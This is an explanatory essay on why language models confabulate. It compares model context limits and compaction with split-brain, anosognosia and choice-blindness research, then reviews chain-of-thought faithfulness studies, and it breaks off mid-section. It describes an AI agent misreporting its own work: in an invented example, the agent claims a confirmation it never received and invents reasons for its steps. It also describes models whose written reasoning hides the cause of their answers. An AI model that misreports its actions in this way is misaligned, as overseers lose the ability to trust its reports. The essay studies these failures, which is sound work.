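# Why language models invent explanations for what they did not observe

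## What a language model can and cannot observe about its own past

In neurology, confabulation is when people with brain damage, especially those with amnesia, answer questions about things they cannot remember with coherent, confident and false accounts, without intending to deceive. Patients do something similar after surgery that cuts the connection between the two halves of the brain, when they explain a movement whose cause was not seen by the half that controls speech. Researchers now use the same word for a behavior of large language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. When asked about something missing from its record, a model often writes a fluent causal explanation when the correct answer would have been "I don't know."

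We don't know whether language models resemble the patients in more than their behavior. To approach that question, we first need to know what a model could have reported truthfully, which depends on how the model works.

### How a model produces text

A language model takes a text, called the context, and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A sampling routine draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the end of the context, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the context "So long and thanks for", where the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the routine draws "all" and adds it to the context, "the" gets a probability of 0.77 in the next round. Each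 token w_i is drawn from P(w_i | w_<i), where w_<i is all the text before it, including the model's own earlier output.

Random sampling already limits what a model could explain. The network supplied odds of 44 to 33, and a random number then selected the word. So if someone asks why the model wrote "all" and not "the", the true answer is partly the odds and partly chance.

The probabilities depend on the weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the model processes enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web. At each position, the training procedure computes a loss of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. (With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.82 when p is 0.44 and 0.05 when p is 0.95.) In post-training, developers train the model further on instructions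 paired with good responses, and then on pairs of responses that people have marked as better and worse.

Prompting a model changes its context and its activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it turns text into probabilities. Unlike training, it does not change the weights, as Jurafsky and Martin point out. An earlier conversation therefore leaves no trace in the weights unless a developer later trains on it. The weights do hold general knowledge, some of which comes from the many passages in which people explain how they did things.

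Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. They generate this chain of thought token by token, like any other text, and later tokens can build on it. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a problem may take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens.

An agent is a model that also makes tool calls, though the model never runs anything itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for the Claude models, describes the process. The model writes a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, and the surrounding application runs the operation. The application then sends the model the original messages, the model's request and the result, and the model continues from there. The model never receives the tool's code. If a weather tool returns yesterday's stored reading, the agent has no sign that the reading is old unless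 the result mentions its age.

### Where a true account could come from

If someone asks a model about something it did ten minutes ago, the content of a true answer can come from three places.

A language model's clearest record of its past is the text still in its context: the user's messages, the tool results, and its own reasoning and replies. It can copy or paraphrase any of this text, but it can still make mistakes, because accuracy and recall get worse as the context fills up, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*.

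A model can also draw on its weights. They can support general statements ("databases return rows") and reasonable guesses about what a model of its kind usually does, but they cannot contain what happened in the current conversation.

Earlier activations are the least obvious source. Today's models are transformers, networks that stack a dozen to a hundred or so layers and compute a separate set of activations at every token position. A mechanism called attention connects the positions. In the simplified version that Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*, give first, the output at position i is a weighted sum over that position and all earlier ones:

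a_i = Σ_{j ≤ i} α_ij x_j

Here x_j is the set of numbers at position j, and α_ij is the share it contributes, which depends on how similar x_j is to x_i. So when a model writes a new token, it can use what the network computed at every earlier position as well as the words there. Those numbers may include information that never appeared in the text, such as another answer the model nearly gave.

A model has limited access to its earlier activations. Each layer combines what the layer below it computed, so the top layer's result at one token can reach later tokens only through the word the model outputs. The weights and the preceding text determine the activations, so running the same text through the same model rebuilds them, as the forum post *notes on transformer consciousness* mentions in passing. Deleting the text therefore deletes them too. The architecture allows a model to consult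 its earlier activations, but only experiments can show whether a trained model does so when it describes itself.

### What drops out of the context

The application resends the conversation on each turn, so a model can observe only as much of its past as the application includes. Anthropic's recent models accept up to a million tokens, and its older ones accept up to 200,000. Long-running agents can exceed either limit, and the usual ways of handling this all remove part of the conversation.

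Chat interfaces may drop the oldest text in a conversation, and reasoning can disappear much sooner. Anthropic automatically strips the reasoning from earlier turns on older Claude models but keeps it by default on newer ones. OpenAI describes a conversation in which inputs and outputs carry over from step to step but reasoning tokens do not, though it urges developers to pass reasoning back during a tool call. A model's context can therefore include its earlier answer but not the reasoning that led to it.

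Tool results are bulky, so developers often clear them. Under the default settings in Anthropic's *Context editing*, clearing begins once the prompt passes 100,000 tokens and spares the three most recent tool uses. The model can still see its own requests. The system replaces each cleared result with a placeholder noting the removal, which is useful because the model can then tell that a result is missing.

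Compaction removes the most from a model's record of its past. A model summarizes the conversation, and the summary replaces the whole history. In Anthropic's example, a transcript approaching 100,000 tokens shrinks to two or three thousand. Developers can have a different, cheaper model write the summary. If the summary says that the agent "checked both registers", the model has that sentence in later turns but no record to check it against. Anthropic lists tasks that need precise recall of early details as a poor fit for compaction. OpenAI compacts a conversation into an encrypted item that people are not meant to read, so someone investigating a strange answer cannot simply look up what the model was working from.

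In all these cases, the application can keep the full history even after the model has lost its record of an event. Outsiders can therefore sometimes catch a false account that the model has no means of correcting.

### One number, three gaps

In an invented example, an agent writing a memo on electric cars reports that a town has 312 public charging points. The full log contains three tool calls: an operators' register returned 298, a national map returned 326, and a request for the town council's own count timed out. The application has since dropped the agent's reasoning but kept the calls and their results. When a manager asks where the 312 came from, the agent replies that it averaged the register and map figures because they covered different months, that it added them column by column and halved the sum, and that the council's count confirmed the result.

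It sounds like careful work. Both figures are in the context, and their mean is 312, but the other statements are wrong in different ways.

The council's count is an observation that never arrived. The context shows as much, since it contains a request and then a timeout. The agent needed no memory and no insight into itself to get this right; it only had to report the timeout, which would have been an honest failure. (Agents do invent results in this way, as experiments from 2025 and 2026 document.)

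No record remains of the reason for averaging. The lost reasoning may have mentioned different months or called the average a compromise. It may also have given no reason, and "average" may simply have been sampled over an alternative that was almost as likely. The activations at the token "312" don't preserve a trace of the reason, even though the token is still in the context. Once the application removes the reasoning, the network recomputes those activations from the shortened text, without the influence of the missing part. The choice might not even have been this model's. If another model compacted the conversation earlier, the 312 could have come from its summary.

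In the example of column-by-column addition, the model cannot inspect its own computation. If the network produced 312 without writing out any steps, no log records how. The weights contain the school method for adding numbers as a description of how people add, but even a complete transcript would not show whether the network added that way.

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, offers a way to put a number on missing information:

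Gap = 1 − I(O; C) / H(C)

C stands for the true causes and O for the signals available to whoever is reasoning about them. H(C) is the uncertainty about the causes, and I(O; C) is how much of it the signals remove. The gap is the fraction that remains. Suppose there were four equally likely reasons for averaging, which is 2 bits of uncertainty, and the surviving context rules out two of them, which removes 1 bit. The gap is then 0.5, and a model that confidently states one of the two remaining reasons has a 50% chance of being right. If the timeout provides no information about the council's count, the gap there is 1. The formula measures only what the signals could support, so a model can have a gap of 0, with everything it needs in its context, and still get the account wrong.

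### Confabulation and the test for it

In both models and patients, confabulation is a false or ungrounded account given without intent to deceive, usually to explain something the speaker has no record of. The council's confirmation fits this definition, but several related phenomena do not.

If the register had been out of date, or if the agent had misread 298 as 289, the memo would contain a factual error but would still be based on a source that existed. People often call every false statement from a model a hallucination, which obscures the difference between this kind of error and a claim with no source.

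A lie requires an intent to deceive. The same sentence would be a lie if the network carried the information that the request had timed out and produced the opposite claim to mislead the manager. Nobody can tell from the sentence alone whether that happened. Chacón Sartori notes that confabulating patients believe their explanations, but suggests only that models' outputs may show a "structural analog". When the intent is unknown, "fabrication" is the safer word. It covers any specific result or action that a model asserts as fact when the claim is wrong or nothing in the record supports it.

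An inference is harmless if the model labels it as one. The model claims no more than the evidence supports when it writes, "312 is the mean of the two figures, so I probably averaged them."

The polish of the text doesn't reveal any of these differences. A reader can judge whether an explanation is coherent without checking it against the world, so coherence is poor evidence that the explanation is true. A usable test has to rely on something other than coherence, and it has two parts.

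The first step is to compare the account with an independent record, such as the application's log or the database's own list of requests. The council's confirmation fails this check immediately. But an account can pass it by luck or by rote. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that describes itself as "a transformer-based language model". The description is correct, but the model can produce it without inspecting its own architecture because it learned the phrase in training.

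The other part of the test is whether the account would change if the facts had been different. Lindsey calls this grounding, and *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts the same criterion. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, likewise require a causal process that links the report to the state it describes. In their example, a model wrote a short poem about elephants and then falsely claimed to have read it aloud several times while revising. They also reject the more plausible steps in the model's account, because imitation of human writers explains them better than any link to what the network did.

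An experimenter can test this by changing a fact F, holding the rest fixed, and checking whether P(account | F = a) differs from P(account | F = b). Sampling alone makes answers vary, so the comparison has to be between rates over many runs. In the charging-point example, the request for the council's count could return 310 in half the runs and 450 in the other half. If the agent writes "the council's count confirmed it" equally often in both, the sentence does not depend on what the council returned. To test the agent's stated reason for averaging, an experimenter could have it reason about different months in half the runs and about a compromise in the rest, then remove that reasoning and ask why it averaged. If it answers "different months" equally often in both halves, that explanation is ungrounded, even in the half where it happens to be true.

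People disagree about which causal routes count as introspection. A model has no direct access to its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw of each token is, but it can estimate the setting from how erratic its text is. Comșa and Shanahan accept that as a minimal case of introspection. Lindsey would not, because Lindsey also requires the influence to stay inside the network and not pass through the model's output. We don't need to settle this disagreement to judge an agent that rereads its context and reports the timeout, because its account is grounded under either view. The disagreement matters more for the column-by-column addition, where there is no text to reread and no log entry to alter. There, an experimenter has to find out how the network actually adds, change the activations that do the adding, and see whether the description changes with them.

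## Invented explanations in split-brain patients, anosognosia and healthy people, 1960s to 2021

People's explanations of their choices usually can't be checked, because there is no independent record of the true cause. Split-brain patients were an exception because an experimenter could give one half of the brain a reason to act and then ask for an explanation that had to come from the other half.

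### The chicken claw and the snow scene

The patients had severe epilepsy that no other treatment had helped. Surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibers that joins the brain's two hemispheres, to keep seizures from spreading. The first operation took place in 1940. Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues began studying patients in the laboratory in the early 1960s. Most patients had far fewer seizures after surgery and reported feeling no different.

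The experiments depend on the brain's wiring. The left hemisphere receives what a person sees to the right of the point they are looking at, and the right hemisphere receives what they see to the left of it. Each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite hand, and speech usually depends on the left hemisphere. In an intact brain, the corpus callosum passes information between the hemispheres. Without it, a patient shown a picture on the left can pick out a matching object with the left hand, but usually cannot say what the picture showed.

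In the 1970s Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient two pictures at once, an experiment Gazzaniga retells in Scientific American's *Spheres of Influence*. Only the left hemisphere received the chicken claw shown on the right, and only the right hemisphere received the snow scene shown on the left. The patient then chose from other pictures in full view. His right hand picked a chicken, which goes with the claw, and his left hand picked a shovel, which goes with the snow. When the experimenters asked why, he said it was simple, that the claw went with the chicken and "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed."

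The part of the patient's explanation about the chicken may well be true, but the part about the shovel almost certainly isn't. The shovel was a match because of the snow, and the snow never reached the hemisphere that controls speech. That hemisphere received the claw and the sight of his left hand on the shovel, and the explanation combines the two. His account of the shovel is ungrounded because, if the experimenters had shown a flower bed instead of the snow, his left hand might have picked the same shovel, and he would have had the same information to explain it with.

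Other patients also invented explanations for their actions and moods. One laughed after the experimenters showed her right hemisphere a command to laugh, and when they asked why, she said, "You guys are so funny!" *A Split-Brain Perspective on Illusionism* (Marinsek and Gazzaniga, 2016) describes a patient who stood up after his right hemisphere received a command to stand. He said he was thirsty and wanted a drink. Another patient gave a thumbs-down to three pictures in a row that only his right hemisphere had received. When the experimenter asked about the third, he said, "Guess I'm antisocial."

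Gazzaniga attributes these answers to an "interpreter", a left-hemisphere process that generates causal explanations for events, including the person's own behavior, from whatever information that hemisphere has. On this theory, the interpreter runs in everyone, and cutting the corpus callosum only makes its mistakes visible.

Some of the evidence comes from a game in which players guess whether a light will come up red or green. Suppose it is red 75% of the time and green 25%, in random order. Always guessing red is right 75% of the time. Guessing red on three-quarters of the trials and green on the rest is right only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time on average, but people tend to play this way, apparently because they are looking for a pattern. Gazzaniga, George Wolford and Michael Miller found that split-brain patients also matched their guesses to the frequencies when the left hemisphere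 did the task, but stuck with the more likely color when the right hemisphere did it. But in later tests with faces, which the right hemisphere is better at recognizing, the right hemisphere matched the frequencies and the left responded at random. The search for patterns may therefore depend on a hemisphere's expertise in the material, and not only on whether it is the left one.

### Doubts about the classic picture

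Researchers have thoroughly tested only ten split-brain patients, by Gazzaniga's count. Surgeons cut every major connection between the hemispheres in some of them and only the corpus callosum in others. Each of the famous explanations is a single remark. Gazzaniga's article doesn't report how often patients said "I don't know", so it is much stronger evidence that these patients can invent reasons than that they always do.

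It is also hard to tell how much the examiner contributes to these explanations. *Stranger than Fiction* quotes the psychologists Max Coltheart and Martha Turner, who hold that confabulation is always an answer to a question, given in place of "I don't know." On this view, the question is part of the phenomenon. "Why did you pick the shovel?" presupposes that there was a reason and that the patient knows it. A cooperative person might offer a guess without saying that it is one. One of Gazzaniga's cases fits this view less well. After the experimenters triggered a bad mood through her right hemisphere, a patient denied seeing anything but suddenly said that she was upset and that the experimenter was upsetting her.

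Split-brain patients don't claim every action as their own. One of the first, in 1940, found herself opening a door with her right hand while her left pushed to close it. She did not explain the conflicting action as something she had intended, but said that the muscles on her left side did not coordinate very well with the rest of her body. Marinsek and Gazzaniga note that she still blamed her muscles, not a second mind.

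The two hemispheres also share more information than the classic picture predicts. In that picture, a patient says they saw nothing on the left while their left hand correctly picks out the object. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) reviews several studies in which patients accurately reported the presence and location of a stimulus anywhere in the visual field, with either hand and even in words. Earlier patients who said they saw "nothing" may have meant that they couldn't tell what the object was.

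Researchers disagree about how the information gets from one hemisphere to the other. Connections deeper in the brain survive the surgery, and each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side. Patients can also cue themselves through small movements. In one demonstration, experimenters flashed a digit to a patient's right hemisphere. He guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down until he reached the right number. This could be two minds communicating through behavior, or one person who knows the number and has trouble saying it. De Haan and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't settle whether a split-brain patient has one conscious mind or two.

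The chicken-shed answer doesn't depend on that dispute. It requires only that the identity of the left-hand picture didn't reach the patient's speech system, and most patients can't compare the identity of pictures across the two halves of the visual field. But the patient probably knew more than the textbook version suggests, and he may have known that something had appeared on the left. If so, he could have said that there was another picture but he couldn't tell what it showed, which would have been a better answer than either the chicken shed or a blank "I don't know".

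### A paralyzed arm and the reasons for not moving it

Some stroke patients don't know that half of their body is paralyzed, which is much harder to overlook than a picture in a split-brain experiment. This condition, called anosognosia for hemiplegia, usually follows damage to the right hemisphere, so the paralysis is usually on the left. *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2025) reports it in 20 to 30% of patients with a right-hemisphere stroke. *The neurological implications of metacognition* gives 10 to 18% for acute stroke patients with weakness on one side.

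If a doctor asks a patient with anosognosia to raise a paralyzed arm and then asks why it didn't move, the patient may answer that the arm is tired or stiff from arthritis, or that they don't feel like moving it. Some insist that they have just raised it. These would be ordinary answers if the arm worked. According to Kim and colleagues, some patients deny the paralysis in words but behave in ways that show some knowledge of it, so the information can be present in the brain without the patient reporting it.

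A leading explanation is that the stroke also damages the brain's ability to check whether a movement happened. When a person decides to move, the brain sends a command to the muscles, predicts what the movement will feel like, and compares that prediction with the signals that come back. In a paralyzed arm the two don't match, which should alert the patient that something is wrong. If the comparison is damaged, the patient doesn't detect the mismatch and may have only the intention to move as evidence that the arm moved. Emotion may contribute too, if knowing about the paralysis would be unbearable. In one experiment with eight patients, inducing a negative emotion improved their awareness of the paralysis.

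Showing patients video of themselves has produced the most striking recoveries of awareness. In 2009 Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues showed a patient a recording of herself, and she recognized her paralysis at once and remained aware of it. A 2015 study found improvement in two more patients. *Metacognition and Perspective-Taking in Alzheimer's Disease* reports that one was 15 days past the stroke and the other 89. In 2024 another team described a fourth patient, who improved dramatically but later became unaware of the paralysis again.

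Four patients are not many, and awareness often returns after a stroke without any treatment. An instant change during a viewing is still hard to put down to gradual recovery. It also narrows down what is wrong. The recording does nothing for the arm or the nerves. It supplies a different kind of evidence, from outside and after the event, when the patient is no longer trying to move, and the patient accepts it. These patients could evidently still judge evidence about a paralyzed arm. They had failed to do so for their own arm while they were using it. (The recordings changed the viewpoint and the timing together, so these cases can't tell us which one mattered.)

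*Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect* argues instead that damage to the right hemisphere tends to leave people unaware of whatever disorder it causes, including spatial neglect, a failure to attend to things on the left. Unawareness of paralysis would then be one instance of this general tendency, or a by-product of unawareness of neglect. A 2018 case makes the by-product explanation less likely, because prism glasses, which shift what the wearer sees to one side, improved a patient's neglect but did not change their unawareness of paralysis.

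### Memory gaps and the check on what fills them

The study of confabulation began with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe loss of memory that follows a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), often after years of heavy drinking. A patient who has been on a ward for a month may say that he spent the morning at the office. Patients are prone to produce such stories when the right answer would be "I don't know." The stories mostly concern the patient's own life, but *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* describes a woman who confabulated for several weeks about events and general knowledge as well. An undiagnosed cancer probably made her confabulation worse.

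In 1901 Karl Bonhoeffer distinguished dreamlike, spontaneous confabulations from "confabulations of embarrassment", which cover a gap in memory, as *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* recounts. Michael Kopelman gave the distinction its modern form in 1987, separating provoked confabulations, which are responses to a question or a memory test, from spontaneous ones, which come without prompting. He regarded provoked confabulations as a normal response to a weak memory, because healthy people make similar errors once their own memories have faded. He suggested that spontaneous ones require damage to the frontal lobes as well as amnesia. Patients sometimes act on spontaneous confabulations, for example by trying to leave the hospital for a meeting.

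A chatbot that explains a choice because a user asked about it has at most done something like provoked confabulation, which in humans doesn't require any brain damage beyond the memory loss itself. An agent that reports an invented result unasked, and then plans its next steps around it, looks more like spontaneous confabulation. An observer who doesn't distinguish the two could easily mistake an ordinary response to missing information for a sign of something more serious.

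Kopelman's proposal already has the basic structure of what psychologists call a two-factor account. Coltheart and colleagues developed such accounts for delusions, and others have extended them to confabulation. The first factor is a missing or wrong signal, such as a lost memory or no feedback that an arm has failed to move, and it explains what the false story is about. The second is a failure of the check that would normally reject the story, and it explains why the person keeps believing it.

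The main argument for a second factor is that the first often occurs without confabulation. Most people with a paralyzed arm know it is paralyzed, and many people with amnesia say they can't remember, so losing the signal can't be enough to cause confabulation. The weakness of these accounts is that researchers are tempted to infer the failed check from the confabulation it is supposed to explain. To avoid this circular reasoning, they need to measure the check with a separate task.

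One candidate mechanism is reality monitoring, which Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye described in 1981 as judging whether a memory came from perception or from one's own mind. In a typical experiment, people see some pictures and only imagine others, and later have to say which were which. Johnson and Raye proposed that memories don't record their source, so people infer it from the memories' qualities. Memories of perceived events tend to include more detail about sensations, time and place, while memories of imagined events contain more traces of the mental work that produced them. The inference usually succeeds, but it can fail when someone has imagined a scene vividly and with little effort, or when brain damage has impaired the ability to make it.

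The experimenter knows which pictures were real, so the task gives a score that doesn't depend on any story the person tells. Jenkinson, Edelstyn and colleagues (2010), in *The Role of Reality Monitoring in Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, applied the idea to paralyzed patients. Confusing planned movements with completed ones would explain why some of them insist that they have moved, since a patient who had only planned to raise an arm would remember raising it.

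*Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* describes two other theories. In the first, confabulations are real memories placed at the wrong time, so the man on the ward did go to the office, but years ago. In the second, they arise when someone tries to reconstruct an event from a deficient memory. Under both theories, patients mostly build their stories from things that did happen, which is one reason the stories sound reasonable.

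Confabulating patients can also be very confident. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* describes a strong feeling of being right and great resistance to correction. Someone who only wanted to please the examiner would presumably give way more easily, which suggests that compliance can't fully explain confabulation, at least in severe cases.

### Shoppers who could not say why

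Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people with healthy brains also often don't know why they do things. Posing as consumer researchers, they asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. They gave reasons for their choice, but no one mentioned position. When asked directly whether position might have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it.

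In another experiment, 81 students memorized word pairs before a word association task. Memorizing the pairs raised the frequency of related answers from 10% to 20% on average. For example, students who had memorized "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

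Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people mostly answer such questions by using theories about what usually causes what, many of them shared across their culture, rather than by looking inward. Their best evidence is that outsiders give the same answers. In one study, students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no measurable difference to the passage's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who had read it said that it increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted an effect very close to the one the readers reported, so the readers' answers show no sign of drawing on private evidence.

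On this view, people are sometimes right about their reasons, but only because the real cause happens to be the one anyone would expect.

Healthy people don't always invent an explanation, though. Nisbett and Wilson cite an example from the psychologist George Miller. If you ask someone for their mother's maiden name and then ask how they came up with it, they usually say that they don't know and that it just came to them. They can't observe this process any more than they can observe how they chose a pair of stockings. People seem to invent confident explanations mainly when they can easily think of a plausible one. Everyone knows reasons for preferring one product to another, but hardly anyone has a theory of how names come to mind.

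Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report. They also found that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests, and their reanalysis of one study showed clear evidence that people did have access to their own processes. They recommended asking under what conditions people have access, rather than whether they have it at all.

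The stocking study cannot show which shoppers were influenced by position. Each shopper chose only once, so the effect appears only in the tally of 52 choices, and some would have picked the right-hand pair anyway. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that skeptical readings of the study misunderstand what introspection is supposed to be about. A shopper who says "this pair felt softer" might be accurately reporting how the stockings felt, even if their position made them seem softer and the report leaves out that cause.

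In 1980, K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued instead that the reliability of a report depends on what information the person has in mind when giving it. People who think aloud during a task can put into words what they are currently attending to, and such reports can be good data. If a researcher waits until later, or asks about something the person never attended to, the person has to fill in the answer by inference. By this standard, "Why did you choose those?" was a poor question to ask Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, and it led them to infer their reasons. Both pairs of researchers expect people to fall back on plausible theories when the information isn't available, and they disagree mainly about how often it is.

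### Reasons for choices people never made

To solve the problem of the tally, researchers needed to catch an individual giving reasons that could not have been their own. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick. The experimenter held up photographs of two women's faces, and the participant pointed to the more attractive one. The experimenter had hidden a copy of the other photograph behind each one. On some trials he laid the pictures face down and slid over the hidden card, so that the participant picked up the face they had just rejected. He then asked why they had chosen it. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe the method as continuing Nisbett and Wilson's work.

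Each of 120 people judged 15 pairs of faces, and the experimenter switched the faces in three of them. After the team excluded two people who had seen through the trick, 354 switched trials remained. Participants noticed 46 of these switches (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% when everything they said in later interviews was counted. They did no better when the two faces looked very different. Of the people who had missed every switch, 84% said they would notice such a switch if someone tried it on them.

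The team then compared the reasons people gave for real choices with the reasons they gave for switched ones. Raters who didn't know which were which found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. People were no more likely to be unable to give a reason when the choice wasn't theirs. Some reasons cited a feature that only the rejected face had, so that feature couldn't have influenced the original choice. Others fitted only the original face, as when someone praised a woman's smile although the face they were now shown wasn't smiling. So at least some participants still had information about their real choice, and it entered their explanations without making them suspicious.

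The 2014 study *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* supports that reading. It had people rate how sympathetic they found others, then confronted them with altered ratings. Most of those who accepted an altered rating could still reproduce their original one, as well as the people who had caught the change could. Forgetting therefore can't explain the effect. These people remembered their original rating but either didn't consult that memory or didn't let it override the rating they were shown.

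Participants might also have noticed the switches and kept quiet. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews had ruled this out, but *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) makes that less certain. The researchers switched photographs on a screen, gave people five seconds to look at each one, and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. The 41 participants in the first experiment reported 56% of the switches as they happened. When asked later which pictures had been wrong, they correctly picked out 84%, with few false alarms. Their pupils had also widened on switches they didn't mention. Of the ten people who never mentioned a switch during the task, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted giving reasons for pictures they had not chosen.

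This doesn't show that the people in the 2005 study noticed too. They saw a physical card trick with three switches rather than eight, and they had less reason to suspect the experimenter. The newer study does show that silence is weak evidence of not noticing. A participant who knows that the picture is wrong and explains the "choice" anyway is going along with the question, not confabulating in the usual sense. Any model that accepts a false premise in a prompt and explains it may be doing the same.

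### How feedback and internal evidence mix

Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021), in *People confabulate with high confidence*, tried to measure directly what people were attending to. Thirty people viewed an overlapping face and spiral on a screen and freely chose which to attend to. The two images pulsed at the same rate but in opposite phase, so a computer could estimate from scalp electrical activity which one a person was attending to. The screen then showed the computer's estimate as feedback on 75% of trials and the other image on the remaining 25%. Participants knew that the feedback was sometimes deceptive. Finally, they reported which image they had attended to and how confident they were.

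Their reports agreed with the brain recording 71% of the time after true feedback and 57% after false feedback. Sixteen people also did the task with no feedback, and their accuracy was between the two. People evidently used both the feedback and introspection, because nearly all of their reports after false feedback would have been wrong if they had only repeated it, and the feedback would have made no difference if they had only looked inward.

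To see when the feedback wins, the team calculated how consistent the internal evidence was on each trial:

consistency = strength of the evidence / variance of the evidence

The strength is how far the brain signal favored one image over the other, and the variance is how much that difference fluctuated. The lower the consistency, the more often people reported what the false feedback had shown them, and the more confident they were when they did. Confident reports were more accurate than hesitant ones after true feedback (80% against 58%), but less accurate after false feedback (46% against 66%). Rebouillat and colleagues compare this to the way people combine sight and touch, giving more weight to the more reliable source. When the internal signal is weak, outside information determines both the person's answer and their confidence in it.

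The confidence result deserves some caution because decoding errors could account for some of the confident "confabulations". In training trials, where the team had told people which image to attend to, the computer identified it correctly only 78% of the time. When the computer was wrong, the "false" feedback showed the image the person had actually attended to, so a person who confidently agreed was right, but the analysis counted them as confabulating. The team found that the strength of the evidence did not differ between correctly and incorrectly decoded training trials, so decoding errors probably don't explain why evidence mattered. The team also asked people only what they had attended to, not why, so the task shows how a false report of a choice arises but not how someone comes up with reasons for it.

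### What a comparison with models has to check

The human cases differ in what went wrong, but each raises the same three questions, about a gap, a fluent generator and a weak check. A comparison with language models has to test each separately, because finding one doesn't establish the others. (Researchers ran versions of several of these human tests on models in 2026.)

Speakers invent explanations when they lack information or when they have it but don't use it in their report. The split-brain patient had no verbal access to the snow scene. Most of the people who accepted altered ratings could still remember the originals but didn't use that information. Similarly, an agent that reports a result while the timeout is still in its context has the relevant information but doesn't use it.

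Language models clearly have a generator that supplies plausible causes. Healthy people have one too, so it is not a sign of damage. Miller's example of the maiden name suggests a sharper test, which is to compare a model's answers to questions that have a stock explanation with its answers to questions that have none. If the model confabulates mainly when a stock explanation exists, the supply of ready-made reasons is probably the cause. If it confabulates just as freely without one, the pressure to answer at all is the more likely cause.

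The check determines whether the speaker states the story as fact, offers it as a guess or withholds it. It can be damaged, as in two-factor accounts of delusion. It can also work but have nothing to compare the story with, which may have been the only problem in the chicken-shed case. Or the speaker may notice the problem and answer anyway, as some of Grassi and colleagues' participants did. These failures need different remedies. Better evidence helps someone whose check works, as the video recordings helped a few paralyzed patients, but it does little for a person or model that has already detected the error and goes along with the question.

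## Written reasoning that leaves out the real cause, 2023 to 2026

A split-brain patient explains a choice after making it, whereas a model that writes a chain of thought gives its reasons before its answer, so the text could be a record of how it reached that answer. Researchers began prompting models to write out their reasoning in the early 2020s, mainly because it improved the models' scores on mathematics and reasoning problems. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), people accepted the steps as the model's reasons because the method worked and the text looked like real reasoning.

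Neither fact tells us what caused an answer. If training rewards only the final answer, a model earns as much for steps it ignored as for steps it used. Many researchers rely on the steps anyway. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers that mention chains of thought. About 22% built a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the steps show what the model computed, and among medical papers the share was 14 of 35. (The shares are approximate. When the team classified 100 of the papers by hand, the two sets of labels were within one level of each other, on a five-level scale, 80% of the time.)

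Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it names the real causes of the answer. Since 2023 they have tested this mostly by changing something and seeing how that affects the answer.

### A planted cause that goes unmentioned

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) biased the prompts they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 toward a particular answer. One version included a few solved multiple-choice questions, with the options reordered so that the right answer always had the same letter. Another version suggested an answer. The models often picked the option that the prompt favored, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of reasoning tasks. Barez and colleagues report that the chains of thought never mentioned the order of the options. When the pattern pointed to a wrong answer, the models wrote detailed arguments for that answer.

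*the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a 2024 post by the blogger nostalgebraist, explains the logic. If the question determined the steps and the steps alone determined the answer, a feature of the prompt that never shows up in the steps could not change the answer. Such a feature did change the answer, so at least one of these assumptions is wrong.

An explanation can fail by omitting a cause that affected the answer or by inventing one that had no effect. Suppose the pattern favors B, and the model writes that B is right because copper conducts electricity best. If the pattern alone determined the answer, the argument about copper is an invention. But the pattern may have made the model more likely to write about copper, and that argument may then have led to B. In that case the argument was a real cause, and the explanation omitted only the pattern's influence.

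Turpin and colleagues' experiment shows that a model's written reasoning can leave out a bias that influenced its answer. It doesn't show which of these two routes the bias took, so it is weaker evidence of invention than people often assume.

### Cutting and corrupting the steps

Researchers can test whether the written steps affect the answer by editing them. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 chains of thought for each question. The chains averaged four sentences. In the first test, the team cut each chain to its first k sentences, for every k from zero to the full length, and asked the model to answer immediately. If the answer was the same as after the full chain, the missing sentences didn't change it.

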